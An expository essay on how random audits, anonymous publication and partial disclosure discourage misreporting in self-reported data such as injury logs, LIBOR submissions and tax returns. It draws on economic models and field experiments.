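# Random Audits and Anonymous Partial Disclosure as Checks on Misreporting in Self-Reported Data

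## Why self-reports go wrong and what can be changed

Self-reported data are figures that a party supplies about itself, and that party knows the truth better than the recipient does. Examples include tax returns, factories' emission logs, the borrowing costs that banks quoted for interest-rate benchmarks, and the results that AI developers publish from safety tests of their own systems. The reporter usually gains more from one answer than from another. Three methods can make a false answer less attractive: checking reports at random, publishing them without names, and publishing only a random part of them. Researchers have mostly studied these methods separately, and evidence that one works does not show that all three would work together.

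A hypothetical example shows the incentives. Twenty firms in one industry each report their number of accidents per 100 workers in the past year to a regulator. The regulator publishes each firm's name and reported rate, along with the industry average, and sends extra inspectors into any industry whose average is above 5. One firm, Alder, had a true rate of 6. The other nineteen averaged exactly 5 and reported honestly. Alder is considering whether to report 4.

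Much of this resembles practice in the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety. OSHA's *Final Rule Issued to Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* summarises a rule that requires each establishment to give its legal company name when it submits its injury data. The public can then look up each establishment's yearly figures in OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data*.

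### Who gains from a low figure

Alder gains from misreporting because its name is attached to the number. A customer may prefer a contractor with a rate of 4 to one with a rate of 6, and an insurer may charge the contractor with the lower rate less. Practitioners and other people in the field told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that injuries go unrecorded partly because employers fear higher workers' compensation costs and losing bids for new work (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2009). This reason for misreporting, to look better as an identified reporter, is called the signalling motive.

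When readers expect shading, an honest firm can look worse than it is. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on what company managers tell investors, gives a simple model. Suppose that shading a report by s points costs the reporter cs²/2, where c sets how steeply the cost rises, and that each point of shading improves the reporter's apparent value by one point. At s points, a little more shading costs cs per point and gains 1 per point, so the reporter stops at s = 1/c. Investors can work this out, so they subtract 1/c from every report. They are not misled, but every reporter still bears the cost of shading. If readers of the accident table assume that every firm has taken off 2 points, they will read Alder's honest 6 as an 8.

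Jiang adds that such perfect correction does not seem to fit the empirical findings. In a richer version that the slides take from Fischer and Verrecchia, investors do not know how much each manager cares about the share price, so their correction is right on average but wrong for any particular firm.

Alder's lie also helps the other nineteen firms. Reporting 4 instead of 6 lowers the industry average from 5.05 to 4.95, which is enough to keep the inspectors away. Alder could want that outcome even if no customer read the table. This is the influence motive, which is the desire to change a published total, average or rule by misreporting, regardless of what readers think each firm reported. An earlier GAO report described the effect in manufacturing. OSHA could inspect only some employers each year, so under-reporting across an industry made its hazardous employers more likely to go uninspected.

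Signalling always gives a firm a reason to report a lower accident rate, whereas the influence motive can favour a lower or a higher one, depending on which benefits the firm. If the regulator gave grants for safety equipment to industries with high averages, Alder might want to report 8, and having its name in the public table would be one of the few things discouraging it.

Banks had two motives to misreport the figures behind LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that averaged banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) distinguishes a "credit-signalling (or stigma) effect", which tempted banks to submit low figures in times of market stress, from traders' interest in moving the overall rate to suit their positions. Bonaldi (2024) makes the same distinction between signalling and a bank's net exposure to the rate.

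Fear of punishment is another reason to lie. If Alder honestly reports 6, it may be inspected and perhaps fined. OSHA tries to calm this fear with a notice in its *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data (Injury Tracking Application)*, which says that recording an injury does not mean that the employer or the worker was at fault. But under *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA's directive for selecting workplaces for its main programme of planned inspections, a high reported rate is a ground for selection, so employers still have reason to worry. Some workers also told nobody about an injury because they feared losing their jobs or a reward for low injury rates, according to the people GAO consulted.

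This fear overlaps with signalling because both depend on the firm's name, but the audiences differ. Customers and insurers learn only what the regulator publishes, while the regulator knows which firm sent which figure.

### Matching the remedy to the motive

If the regulator takes the names off the public table, customers can't tell that the 4 is Alder's, which mostly removes the signalling motive. The influence motive doesn't change, because the average is the same with or without names. To weaken that motive, the regulator has to reduce each report's effect on the average. Alder's 2-point lie moves the average by 0.1 with twenty firms, but would move it by only 0.02 with a hundred.

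The Wheatley Review (2012), the final report on LIBOR, similarly matched its remedies to the motives for misreporting. It recommended delaying publication of each bank's individual submission for at least three months, partly so that nobody would read it as a signal of creditworthiness. The delay was also meant to stop banks from using each other's latest figures to estimate how their own submissions would affect the rate. The regulator would still see every submission immediately. The review also favoured larger panels of banks, so that no single submission could shift the rate much.

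Neither remedy helps when a firm fears the regulator. In that case, it helps to have a rule that an honestly reported bad figure brings no penalty by itself, or to separate the office that collects the figures from the office that punishes. But a regulator that promises not to act on high accident rates gives up one of its main reasons for collecting them.

Random audits address more motives for lying than the other remedies do, because they make a lie risky whatever Alder hoped to gain by it. Fear of punishment still matters, because escaping punishment is part of what a firm gains by lying. The more harshly firms are treated for honestly reporting bad results, the stronger the audits have to be.

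### Misleading without a false number

Misreporting means knowingly reporting a false figure, or choosing which results to report so that the report misleads. Suppose Alder has three plants of equal size with accident rates of 2, 4 and 12, so its true rate is the average, 6. If Alder reports on only the first two plants, it can state a rate of 3, and every number in its report will be correct.

A firm can also alter the events that determine what it must report. US employers must record an injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid, so an employer can keep an injury off the log by getting a doctor to give less treatment than the worker needs. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed had faced this kind of pressure from employers or workers. An inspector who compares the log with the worker's medical file will find nothing wrong, because the file shows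 no treatment beyond first aid.

An auditor can therefore catch selective reporting only if the rules specify in advance what a complete report contains and the auditor can see what the firm left out as well as what it sent. For Alder, that means a list of all its plants and access to its workers.

### Terms and symbols

An audit checks a report against evidence. In a random audit, the auditor chooses at random which reports to check. The audit probability, a, is the chance that a given report is audited. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the auditor finds a lie when an audited report contains one.

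a and d can be low for different reasons. When GAO examined OSHA's checks on employers' injury records, the agency was auditing about 250 of some 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year, which puts a at roughly 1 in 520. The way OSHA ran the audits also lowered d. Inspectors came about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. They relied largely on records the employer handed over, and they interviewed workers in only about half of the audits. An OSHA contractor calculated from these audits that the employers' records were more than 90% accurate. That figure is hard to trust without some idea of d, because every omission the inspectors missed counted as an accurate record.

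The gain, b, is what the reporter gets from an undetected lie. For Alder, this is the contracts it wins, the cheaper insurance and the inspections it avoids. The penalty, F, is what the reporter loses, in addition to that gain, when a lie is detected. Honest reporting is the better choice for the reporter when a, d and F are together large enough to outweigh b.

Disclosure means making records public. The regulator can disclose all of them or a random subset, and the published share, q, is the fraction of all records that it draws at random and publishes. De-identification means removing the names and other details that tie a record to its reporter. Removing the name alone is seldom enough. Date of birth, sex and ZIP code together single out an estimated 87% of the US population, according to research by Sweeney cited on a University of Washington course page, and in an industry of twenty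 firms the number of employees may identify a firm. Re-identification means using such details and outside knowledge to work out whose record it is.

Commitment means announcing a binding rule for auditing or publishing before anyone reports. Without it, a regulator that received plausible reports would be tempted to skip the audits to save money, and firms that foresaw this would have little reason to fear them. The OSHA directive is a partial commitment. In it, the agency announces that it will inspect a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates, to verify the data, and a random sample of those that sent no data. Software selects the workplaces, and a local office that has started on a batch must finish it. But the agency wrote the directive and can replace it, so the commitment is weaker than one written into law.

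When conflicts of interest are disclosed matters as much as the disclosure rule. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts with such conflicts. An auditor first commits to one of three rules: publish nothing about the conflicts, publish each expert's conflict by name, or publish only the number of experts who lean each way. The experts then file sealed reports that they cannot change, and the auditor applies the rule afterward. If the count came out earlier, experts could adapt their reports to it. Even when the conflicts are disclosed anonymously, the reports carry the experts' names, so the model does not test schemes that make reports anonymous.

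### One report from submission to release

Before the firms report, the regulator commits to auditing two of the twenty reports and publishing five, choosing each group in a separate random draw. Each report therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being audited (a) and a 1 in 4 chance of being published (q).

Alder submits its figure of 4 under its own name. The regulator needs the name to know which plants to visit and to check that every firm has reported. Submitting the figure does not by itself weaken the signalling or influence motive. It does give the firm reason to fear punishment, because the regulator can link the figure to the firm. Only a promise about how the regulator will treat bad figures that are honestly reported can ease that fear.

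Next, the regulator runs a confidential random audit. It draws two firms and sends auditors to them without telling the public which ones, because customers might take a visit as a sign of guilt. If it draws Alder and the auditor finds the missing accidents, Alder pays F and the regulator corrects the record to 6. This step affects both signalling and influence. If auditors find half of the lies at the firms they visit (d = 0.5), Alder's chance of getting caught is 1 in 20.

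A second draw selects five records for publication, whether or not an auditor has checked them. It mainly reduces the signalling motive, because a false record can't impress customers unless it is published. If every plant files its own record, the draw also prevents Alder from choosing its best plant's record for publication. It reduces the influence motive less than one might expect, because each record counts for more in an average of five than in an average of twenty.

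The regulator then removes the names from the five records, along with any detail, such as location or headcount, that would identify a particular firm. This step is meant to reduce signalling. It does not weaken the influence motive and can even make it easier to act on, because a firm that wanted to push the average up could now report 8 without harming its reputation.

The release gives outsiders five unnamed accident rates, which they can compare with other evidence such as insurance claims. The regulator also publishes the industry average, calculated from all twenty reports. If no auditor caught Alder's lie, that average is 4.95, and the extra inspectors do not come.

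## How random audits make honest reporting pay

If Alder reports 4 instead of 6, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught. We can use a, d, b and F to calculate whether that risk is enough to keep it honest.

The chance that an audit happens and exposes the lie is a times d, or ad. In that case Alder forfeits the gain and ends up F worse off than an honest firm. Otherwise, with probability 1 − ad, it keeps b. Its expected return from lying is therefore

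(1 − ad)b − adF

An honest report earns 0 on this scale. Lying stops paying when the expression falls to 0 or below, and rearranging it gives the honesty condition:

ad ≥ b/(b + F)

Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9, so the right-hand side is 1/10. If auditors catch every lie in the reports they audit (d = 1), the regulator has to audit at least 10% of reports. If they catch only half (d = 0.5), it has to audit at least 20%. Alder's regulator audits 10% with d = 0.5, so Alder would gain 0.5 on average by lying. At that audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 19 to remove that gain.

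| Penalty F, when the gain b is 1 | Audit rate needed if auditors find every lie | Audit rate needed if auditors find half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | no rate is enough |

The bottom row shows why the quality of an audit can matter more than the number of audits. If auditors find fewer than one lie in ten, a penalty of 9 times the gain won't deter lying, even if they audit every firm every year. At OSHA's old rate of about 1 audit per 520 high-hazard worksites, the penalty would have had to be 519 times the gain, even if inspectors caught every lie.

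Wrongly accusing honest firms also raises the required audit rate. Suppose that auditors find half of the lies but also wrongly accuse one in ten of the honest firms they visit, and that those firms pay the penalty of 9. The regulator then has to audit about 24% of reports instead of 20%, because firms that report honestly also risk the penalty.

### Large penalties and their limits

Audits cost money and fines cost very little, so the cheapest way to satisfy the formula seems to be a huge penalty and hardly any audits. With a gain of 1 from misreporting and a penalty of 9,999, one audit per 10,000 reports would be enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, worked out when this reasoning holds. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. If offenders respond only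 to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, society saves money by pushing the probability towards zero and raising the punishment enough to keep the product the same.

The result depends on how people feel about risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of punishment, while the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. In his framework, this means that the offenders liked risk, and rare checks with enormous penalties are no longer clearly the best choice for deterring such people. Those estimates concern crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how companies report accidents.

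Penalties are also limited. In *Samurai Accountant*, a theory of auditing, Border and Sobel (1987) assume that nobody can pay more than they own. They add that courts and constitutions rule out some punishments that would otherwise work. Economists at Caltech set a similar limit in their models of tax compliance, where taxes and fines together can't exceed a taxpayer's income.

A cap on F sets a minimum audit rate for deterring lies, and that minimum is higher for larger lies. If F is capped at 9, a lie worth 1 is deterred once the chance of detection reaches 10%, but a lie worth 3 is deterred only once the chance reaches 25%. A regulator that sets its audit rate for the typical case may therefore deter firms from understating their accident rates by a point while the worst offenders still gain by lying.

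When the penalty is capped, a regulator can strengthen the incentive to report honestly by rewarding firms that pass an audit. If a firm receives R whenever an audit finds nothing wrong, a liar who is caught also loses that payment, and the condition becomes ad ≥ b/(b + F + R). With b = 1, F = 1 and d = 1, a reward of 2 cuts the necessary audit rate from 50% to 25%, but the regulator must pay the reward to every honest firm it audits. In theory, a tiny chance of a huge reward would make every firm honest, just as a tiny chance of a huge penalty would. Border and Sobel rule this out because at some point nobody would believe the offer.

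### Why chance beats a fixed rule

A regulator could announce exactly which reports it will check instead of choosing them at random. Townsend (1979) analysed such a rule in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. One party knows how a project turned out, and the other can learn the outcome only if someone pays for verification. Under the best fixed rule, the informed party pays a constant sum without a check when the outcome is good, and every outcome below a cut-off triggers verification. This closely resembles a bond, where the lender examines the borrower's books only after a default. Townsend also showed that random verification can leave both parties better off.

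If a 10% chance of an audit is enough to meet the honesty condition, and so deter a lie, auditing every suspicious report costs ten times as much as necessary.

Border and Sobel give an example with numbers. A collector wants to raise money from people who own 1, 2 or 3 units of wealth, and each audit costs 1 unit. An audit always reveals the truth, and a liar whom the collector audits loses everything. The scheme that raises the most money after audit costs works like this:

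| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment due | Chance of an audit | Payment if the audit confirms the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no audit |

A person who owns 3 units keeps 0.8 by reporting truthfully. Reporting 2 would leave them 1 unit with probability 4/5, and reporting 1 would leave them 2 units with probability 2/5, so either lie is also worth 0.8 on average. The collector has set each audit rate just high enough that lying gains nothing, and raises 1.10 units per person after paying for audits. The best fixed rule, which audits each kind of report always or never, raises only 1.00 per person from the same population.

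This scheme audits low reports most often because people lie by underreporting, and the highest report needs no audit because nobody gains by making it falsely. For accident rates, the regulator would most often audit the firms that report the fewest accidents. A tax authority can base the chance of an audit on a taxpayer's statement because the taxpayer has to file it before anyone investigates. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, point out that this isn't possible for most crimes, such as burglary, where the offender files no statement.

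In the later paper *Information constrained insurance*, Townsend calculated how much more is lost under simpler audit rules. Two people insure each other, and one of them has needs that only that person can observe. Together they have 10 units of goods, and checking a claim uses up half a unit. In one set of examples, hidden information causes a loss equivalent to 1.2% of the pair's goods under the best audit scheme, which never checks the smallest claimed need and checks the largest about 48% of the time. The loss rises to 2.3% if every claim must face the same audit probability, and to 2.6% if each claim must be either always or never audited. These figures are computed for particular preferences, so the ranking of the schemes is more useful than the sizes of the losses.

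Border and Sobel assume that people care only about their average payoff. Mookherjee and Png studied the same problem with people who dislike risk. According to Border and Sobel, honest people in that case still prefer an audit to no audit, but it is no longer efficient to use terms as extreme as taking everything before an audit and returning it all afterward.

All these schemes assume that people tell the truth when lying would bring them exactly the same return. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, instead assume that people settle on whichever stable pattern of reports is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, a modest claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and a false high claim brings a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes it. The gain from lying is 1, so the critical audit rate is 1/4. At exactly 25%, people might all lie, because lying and honesty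 bring the same return. A slightly higher rate makes honesty pay more than lying and adds almost nothing to the cost of auditing.

### When nobody binds the auditor

The collector is most tempted to skip announced audits when the plan succeeds in making people report honestly, because auditing an honest report uncovers no misreporting. In Border and Sobel's scheme, the collector may even have to refund money after such an audit.

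Economists call the situation without a binding plan an inspection game. Let c be the cost of an audit, v the value to the auditor of exposing a lie, and f the share of reports that are false. An audit brings in fdv on average. If that exceeds c, the auditor checks everyone and firms stop lying. If it falls short of c, the auditor checks nobody and firms lie freely. The only stable outcome lies between these, where

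f = c/(dv)

and firms face exactly the audit rate at which lying and honesty pay equally. With c = 1, v = 25 and d = 0.5, 8% of reports stay false. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9, the auditor checks 20% of them.

The penalty does not appear in the formula for f. Raising the penalty from 9 to 19 halves the audit rate to 10%, but the share of false reports stays at 8% unless the auditor keeps the fines, which would raise v. Without commitment, a harsher penalty mostly reduces the auditor's work. Cheaper audits, more thorough audits or a larger bonus for exposing a lie would reduce lying.

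Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde brought this way of thinking to taxation in 1986. *The Tax Compliance Game* criticises earlier theory for considering only the taxpayer's decision, and treats evasion as an interaction between the taxpayer and the enforcement agency. A related paper, *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance* (1983), adds taxpayers who are honest whatever the incentives, and finds that total compliance stays the same when the share of calculating taxpayers rises. The formula above suggests that this is because the auditor's costs and rewards fix the share of false reports at which auditing is just worthwhile, so if there are more potential liars, each must lie less often.

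Regulators have some ways to commit themselves to an audit policy. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can do as well as it would under full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. It would do worse if it committed to the same totals but made the audit decisions itself. Border and Sobel similarly suggest that the bandits in their model might create a bureaucracy whose officials have reasons to follow the audit schedule. They also consider bandits whose only credible promise is to take everything from anyone they audit. For these bandits, random audits have no advantage over a fixed rule.

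McCubbin, reviewing tax enforcement models for the US Treasury, noted that models with and without strategic auditors both imply a need for close coordination between the people who write tax policy and the people who administer it. Coordination matters in practice because legislators usually set F and the agency sets a, while the honesty condition depends on both.

### Where to aim scarce audits

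Suppose the regulator of Alder's industry can afford one thorough audit a year (d = 1), the gain from lying is 1 and the penalty is 9. If the regulator draws from all twenty firms, each has a 5% chance of being audited, which is half the chance needed to keep a firm honest, so all twenty lie. If it instead names ten firms in advance and draws only from those, each of the ten faces a 10% chance and has no reason to lie. The other ten can lie safely, but half the industry now reports honestly at the same cost to the regulator.

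When a budget is too small to deter everyone, strong incentives for some people can work better than weak incentives for all. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) attributes this finding to Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), who studied police crackdowns, and cites related results by Lazear (2006). The people in the targeted group have to know that they are in it, or the crackdown won't deter them. When the budget is large enough to deter everyone, spreading the audits works better. Two audits a year would give each of the twenty firms the necessary 10% chance of being audited, while concentrating them on ten firms would deter only those ten.

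A regulator can also save audits by penalizing firms less when they correct their own false reports. Suppose Alder's head office discovers, after filing, that a plant manager left accidents off the log. If the chance of detection is 12%, keeping quiet costs the firm 0.12 × 10, or 1.2, on average. Alder will therefore keep quiet if correcting the report costs the full 10, but will come forward if it costs slightly less than 1.2. The charge must not fall below 1, the gain from the lie, or firms could profit by lying first and confessing later. Kaplow and Shavell made the general case in 1994 for leniency toward people who report their own violations of the law. The regulator gets a corrected record without using an audit to find the error, and firms have no more reason to lie than before.

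The regulator can also let firms compete to avoid an audit. In a tournament audit, it ranks the reports and checks those that look most suspicious. Song, in *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting*, compares this with purely random selection. Under random selection, Alder's chance of an audit is the same whether it understates its accident rate by one point or three. In a tournament, each extra point moves Alder up the auditor's list, which makes the auditor more likely to catch the whole understatement.

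In Song's theoretical model, tournament audits reduce average misreporting and the differences in misreporting between firms, compared with random audits. The size of the reduction doesn't depend on how much firms differ in their cost of misreporting. The advantage shrinks when the regulator can afford more audits, when auditors miss more lies and when firms are more averse to risk. Song then tested both kinds of audit by having people play the same game in a laboratory. The tournament reduced misreporting by less than the model predicted, because participants facing random audits lied less than expected. Song attributes this to risk aversion, since people who fear being picked for an audit need less incentive to report honestly.

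Comparing firms with their peers has a weakness that a laboratory game may not reveal. If all twenty firms take 2 points off their reported figures, their ranking stays the same and none stands out. A firm that really is unusually safe will also look suspicious every year. A regulator can guard against both problems by choosing some firms to audit by rank and the rest at random, although Song's results don't show what mix would be best.

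Das and colleagues, by contrast, find that under their assumptions a regulator that adjusts its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports does no better than one that fixes a rate for each kind of report beforehand. They assume, among other things, a population so large that no single report changes the pattern. This may be reasonable for millions of benefit claims, but it fails in an industry of twenty firms, where one firm's report can push another up or down the ranking.

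### Inspectors who take bribes or cut corners

Everything above assumes that auditors report what they find. An inspector who discovers Alder's missing accidents might accept a bribe to stay silent, and in that case d depends on money as well as skill.

Ortner and Chassang model an offender, an inspector who sees the offence, and an employer who relies on the inspector's report. Suppose the offence is worth 1 to the offender, who loses 2 if prosecuted, and the employer discovers half of all false reports and fires the inspectors responsible. An inspector who earns w then loses w/2 in wages on average by taking a bribe. With a fixed wage, the employer has to pay 2 to make bribery unprofitable, because the inspector then wants at least 1 to stay silent, which is all the offence was worth.

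Now suppose the employer pays half of the inspectors 2 and the others nothing, and offenders can't tell which is which. A bribe of 1 satisfies every inspector but uses up the whole profit. A tiny bribe satisfies only the unpaid inspectors, so half of the time the offender faces prosecution, at an average cost of 1. Neither bribe leaves a profit, and the average wage has fallen from 2 to 1. The best spread of wages lowers the average further, to about 0.61. Ortner and Chassang report a saving of more than 50% whenever prosecution costs the offender at least twice what the offence brings in.

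These wages are best understood as the part of an inspector's pay that is at stake, since nobody would work for nothing. Ortner and Chassang compare the highly paid group to the New York police officers who posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell the two kinds of inspector apart has to either risk offering too small a bribe or pay more than the work is worth. The scheme works only if inspectors can't prove to offenders what they earn, whereas a crackdown has to be public to have any effect.

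Random pay can also backfire. Inspectors may already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and offenders can't see that either. Suppose a pay cut raises the chance that an inspector accepts a certain bribe by more than an equal pay rise lowers it. Spreading wages out then increases the average chance that the bribe succeeds, so the employer should pay everyone the same. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay can either help or backfire, depending on how scruples vary among inspectors.

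They also warn against judging such a scheme by the total number of offences that inspectors report, because the total can fall when there are fewer offences or when more inspectors take bribes. They suggest instead comparing the reports of inspectors on different wages under the existing scheme. Shifting slightly towards the wages that produce more reports, while keeping the budget unchanged, reduces offending.

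Bonuses for finding lies might deter bribery. *Monitoring and Collusion*, a theoretical paper on auditors and company managers, derives such fees from a simple model, but observes that in practice the threat of lawsuits is the main control on auditors.

An auditor who takes no bribes may still do too little. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) analyses an auditor who can work harder to detect a bad firm, at an increasing cost, and who is liable if a later check exposes a wrong clean report. The auditor's best level of effort is proportional to the chance of that check, so if the person relying on the audit commits to checking twice as often, the auditor works twice as hard, up to the point where every bad firm is detected. A regulator can therefore raise d by repeating some finished audits, chosen at random.

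### How many records to check

A regulator may want to know whether a collection of reports contains any lies at all, apart from whether it has deterred each firm. If a share f of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of records are false, 150 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The auditor can use the same calculation to interpret a clean result. If 2% or more of the records were false, the chance of finding none in 150 checks would be less than 5%.

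The formula assumes that auditors recognise every false record they examine. If they recognise only half (d = 0.5), f becomes f times d, or 1%, and the chance of finding at least one false record drops to 78%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 300 checks. The formula also assumes a large pool. In a pool of 300 records, 6 of them false, 150 thorough checks would have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one, because the auditor never draws the same record twice. The draw also has to be random, since firms that volunteer for an audit are likely to be those that reported honestly.

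A sample large enough to reveal lying may be much too small to discourage it. If 150 audits cover an industry of 10,000 firms, each firm has a 1.5% chance of being audited, and even if auditors make no mistakes, the penalty would have to be about 66 times the gain from lying to keep firms honest. In an industry of 300 firms, the same 150 audits give each firm a 50% chance of being audited, and a penalty equal to the gain is enough.

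## What random audits achieved in tax, public works and pollution

The honesty condition describes a reporter who weighs the risk of an audit before filing. Testing it directly requires raising that risk for randomly chosen reporters and comparing their reports with everyone else's, as a few experiments have done. Most studies instead look at how people behave after an audit, which is easier to observe. The two kinds of study can produce different results, because an audit may make the audited firm more honest without making other firms worry about being audited.

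### Income that someone else also reports

Tax authorities can check some figures without sending anyone out. They can compare the wages a worker declares with the wages the employer reports, but nobody files a similar report for a plumber who takes cash.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of income in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

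The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties had reported most income. A year later, both the audits and the letters had raised the income that people reported themselves, but neither had changed the income that third parties reported. The honesty condition would predict this pattern. A false wage will almost certainly be detected even without an audit, so the threat of one adds little, whereas for the plumber an audit is the main risk.

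Kleven and colleagues also tested whether people evade more tax when they gain more by it. Danish tax rates jump at certain income levels, so a person just above one of these levels saves more by hiding some income than a person just below it. Higher rates did increase evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance. There is no strong theoretical reason to expect a large effect on evasion. If the fine is a fixed multiple of the tax evaded, a higher tax rate raises b and F in the same proportion, so the audit rate needed for honesty does not change.

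As with OSHA's checks on injury records, these figures leave out whatever the auditors missed, so the gap between the two kinds of income may have been wider than measured. Denmark collects an unusual amount of information from employers and banks, so the low overall figure may not apply to countries that collect less.

*Hard versus Soft Intervention* (Lange, 2025) compared 1,974 randomized audits of firms with 8,000 information letters, which cost far less than audits. The audits immediately increased the payroll tax that firms paid, and the letters had a weaker effect. The change seemed to persist two years later, which Lange links to firms having revised their estimate of the chance of an audit. Letters may become less effective once firms notice that nobody follows them up.

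### How long one audit keeps working

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed people in a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. For five years after an audit, people reported owing more tax than they otherwise would have. Only people whose returns contained errors responded, so auditing someone whose return was correct could improve later reporting only through its effect on others.

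The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. One likely reason is that an audit gives the authority information it can use to check later returns. If an auditor finds that someone receives a pension, the authority will notice when the pension is missing from the next return. But a trader's profits can fall for many honest reasons, so last year's audited figure is a poor check on this year's.

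American evidence is similar. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, which uses random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from 2006 to 2009, reports that tax payments rose substantially in the following years, but that the rise was short-lived where no third party reported the income. People with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less than others. A small firm's accident rate is also volatile, since a single bad week can double it. If the same mechanism applies, one audit would not keep Alder reporting honestly for long.

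The later change in behaviour can bring in more money than the audit itself. In the British data, it accounted for 60% to 65% of all revenue from an audit, or about 1.5 to 1.9 times what the audit recovered at once. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates from random IRS audits in the United States that later payments came to at least three times the initial revenue. With those payments included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

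Boning and colleagues used the IRS's 40% cut in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014 to check whether these returns shrink as an agency does more audits. The audits at the margin returned more per dollar than the average audit, even though an agency would be expected to pick the most promising cases first. They brought in roughly as much revenue but cost less, since the cost per audit falls when an agency does many. All of these revenue figures come from comparing audited and unaudited people, so they leave out any extra tax that people paid only because they heard that audits were happening.

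In Norway, taxpayers whom random audits found to be noncompliant reported more accurately for the next six years although they paid no penalty, according to *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*. Under the honesty condition, lying is worthwhile when F is zero unless detection is certain, so something other than a fine must have improved their reporting. The study suggests that getting caught was itself a deterrent, and that some people learned rules they had misunderstood. Learning the rules would also help with accident logs, where some omissions are mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a manager from leaving accidents out on purpose.

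A single audit may also not be enough. *One and Done or Repeat Inspections?* (Henning, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2025) examined Ugandan firms' tax filings from 2013 to 2021. Among firms that filed consistently, audits raised the value-added tax they owed, but the whole effect came from firms audited more than once. In Finland, by contrast, Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2025) found an immediate and lasting rise in reported profits after an audit. The Finnish research institute VATT puts the rise at 12%, or about €2,000 a year per firm, and says it lasted throughout a five-year follow-up.

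These last two studies compared audited firms with similar unaudited firms, but the audits were not random. The Finnish authority chose firms it thought risky, and a tax office may audit a firm again because it expects to find more there. Matching firms on their past figures only partly corrects for this selection, so the British and American results are stronger evidence of the effects of audits.

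### Village roads and municipal budgets

Investigators can sometimes check officials' accounts of public spending by measuring what the money bought. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) did this for more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken treated the difference between their estimate and the official cost as missing money.

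In about half of the Indonesian villages in a study of road projects, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, and the officials running the projects knew this. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. Officials put more of the materials they had paid for into the roads, while the prices in the village accounts did not change. The audits had an effect even though the auditors came from the projects' usual monitoring agency, which many people considered corrupt.

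This experiment is one of the most direct tests of the effect of audit probability, but it compares only the two ends of the range. If the 8.5-point fall were spread evenly, it would come to about 0.9 points for every extra 10 points of audit probability. The fall may not be even, because deterring larger gains takes a higher audit rate, and the experiment can't show how many officials would already have stopped stealing at, say, 20%.

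Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when every project faced an audit. Perhaps auditors overlooked some of the theft, or officials expected mild consequences. The engineers may also have underestimated the cost of building a road. Such an error would affect both groups of villages alike, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either percentage.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking by inviting more of them to project meetings and handing out comment forms. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Workers have a personal reason to complain about unpaid wages, whereas a thinner layer of gravel harms each villager only slightly. The comment forms worked only when schools distributed them, which bypassed village officials.

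*Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), complicates this result. Inviting villagers to take part had a large effect on missing money in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. The paper argues that people leave the checking to auditors when they trust them to do it. If so, adding public scrutiny to a strong audit may achieve less than their separate effects would suggest.

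Brazil's anti-corruption programme comes closer to a true random audit. A lottery selected municipalities, and auditors examined how each had spent federal funds. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by a Brazilian university, counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery drew some places more than once. Because chance decided which places had been audited before, researchers can compare auditors' findings there with those from places audited for the first time.

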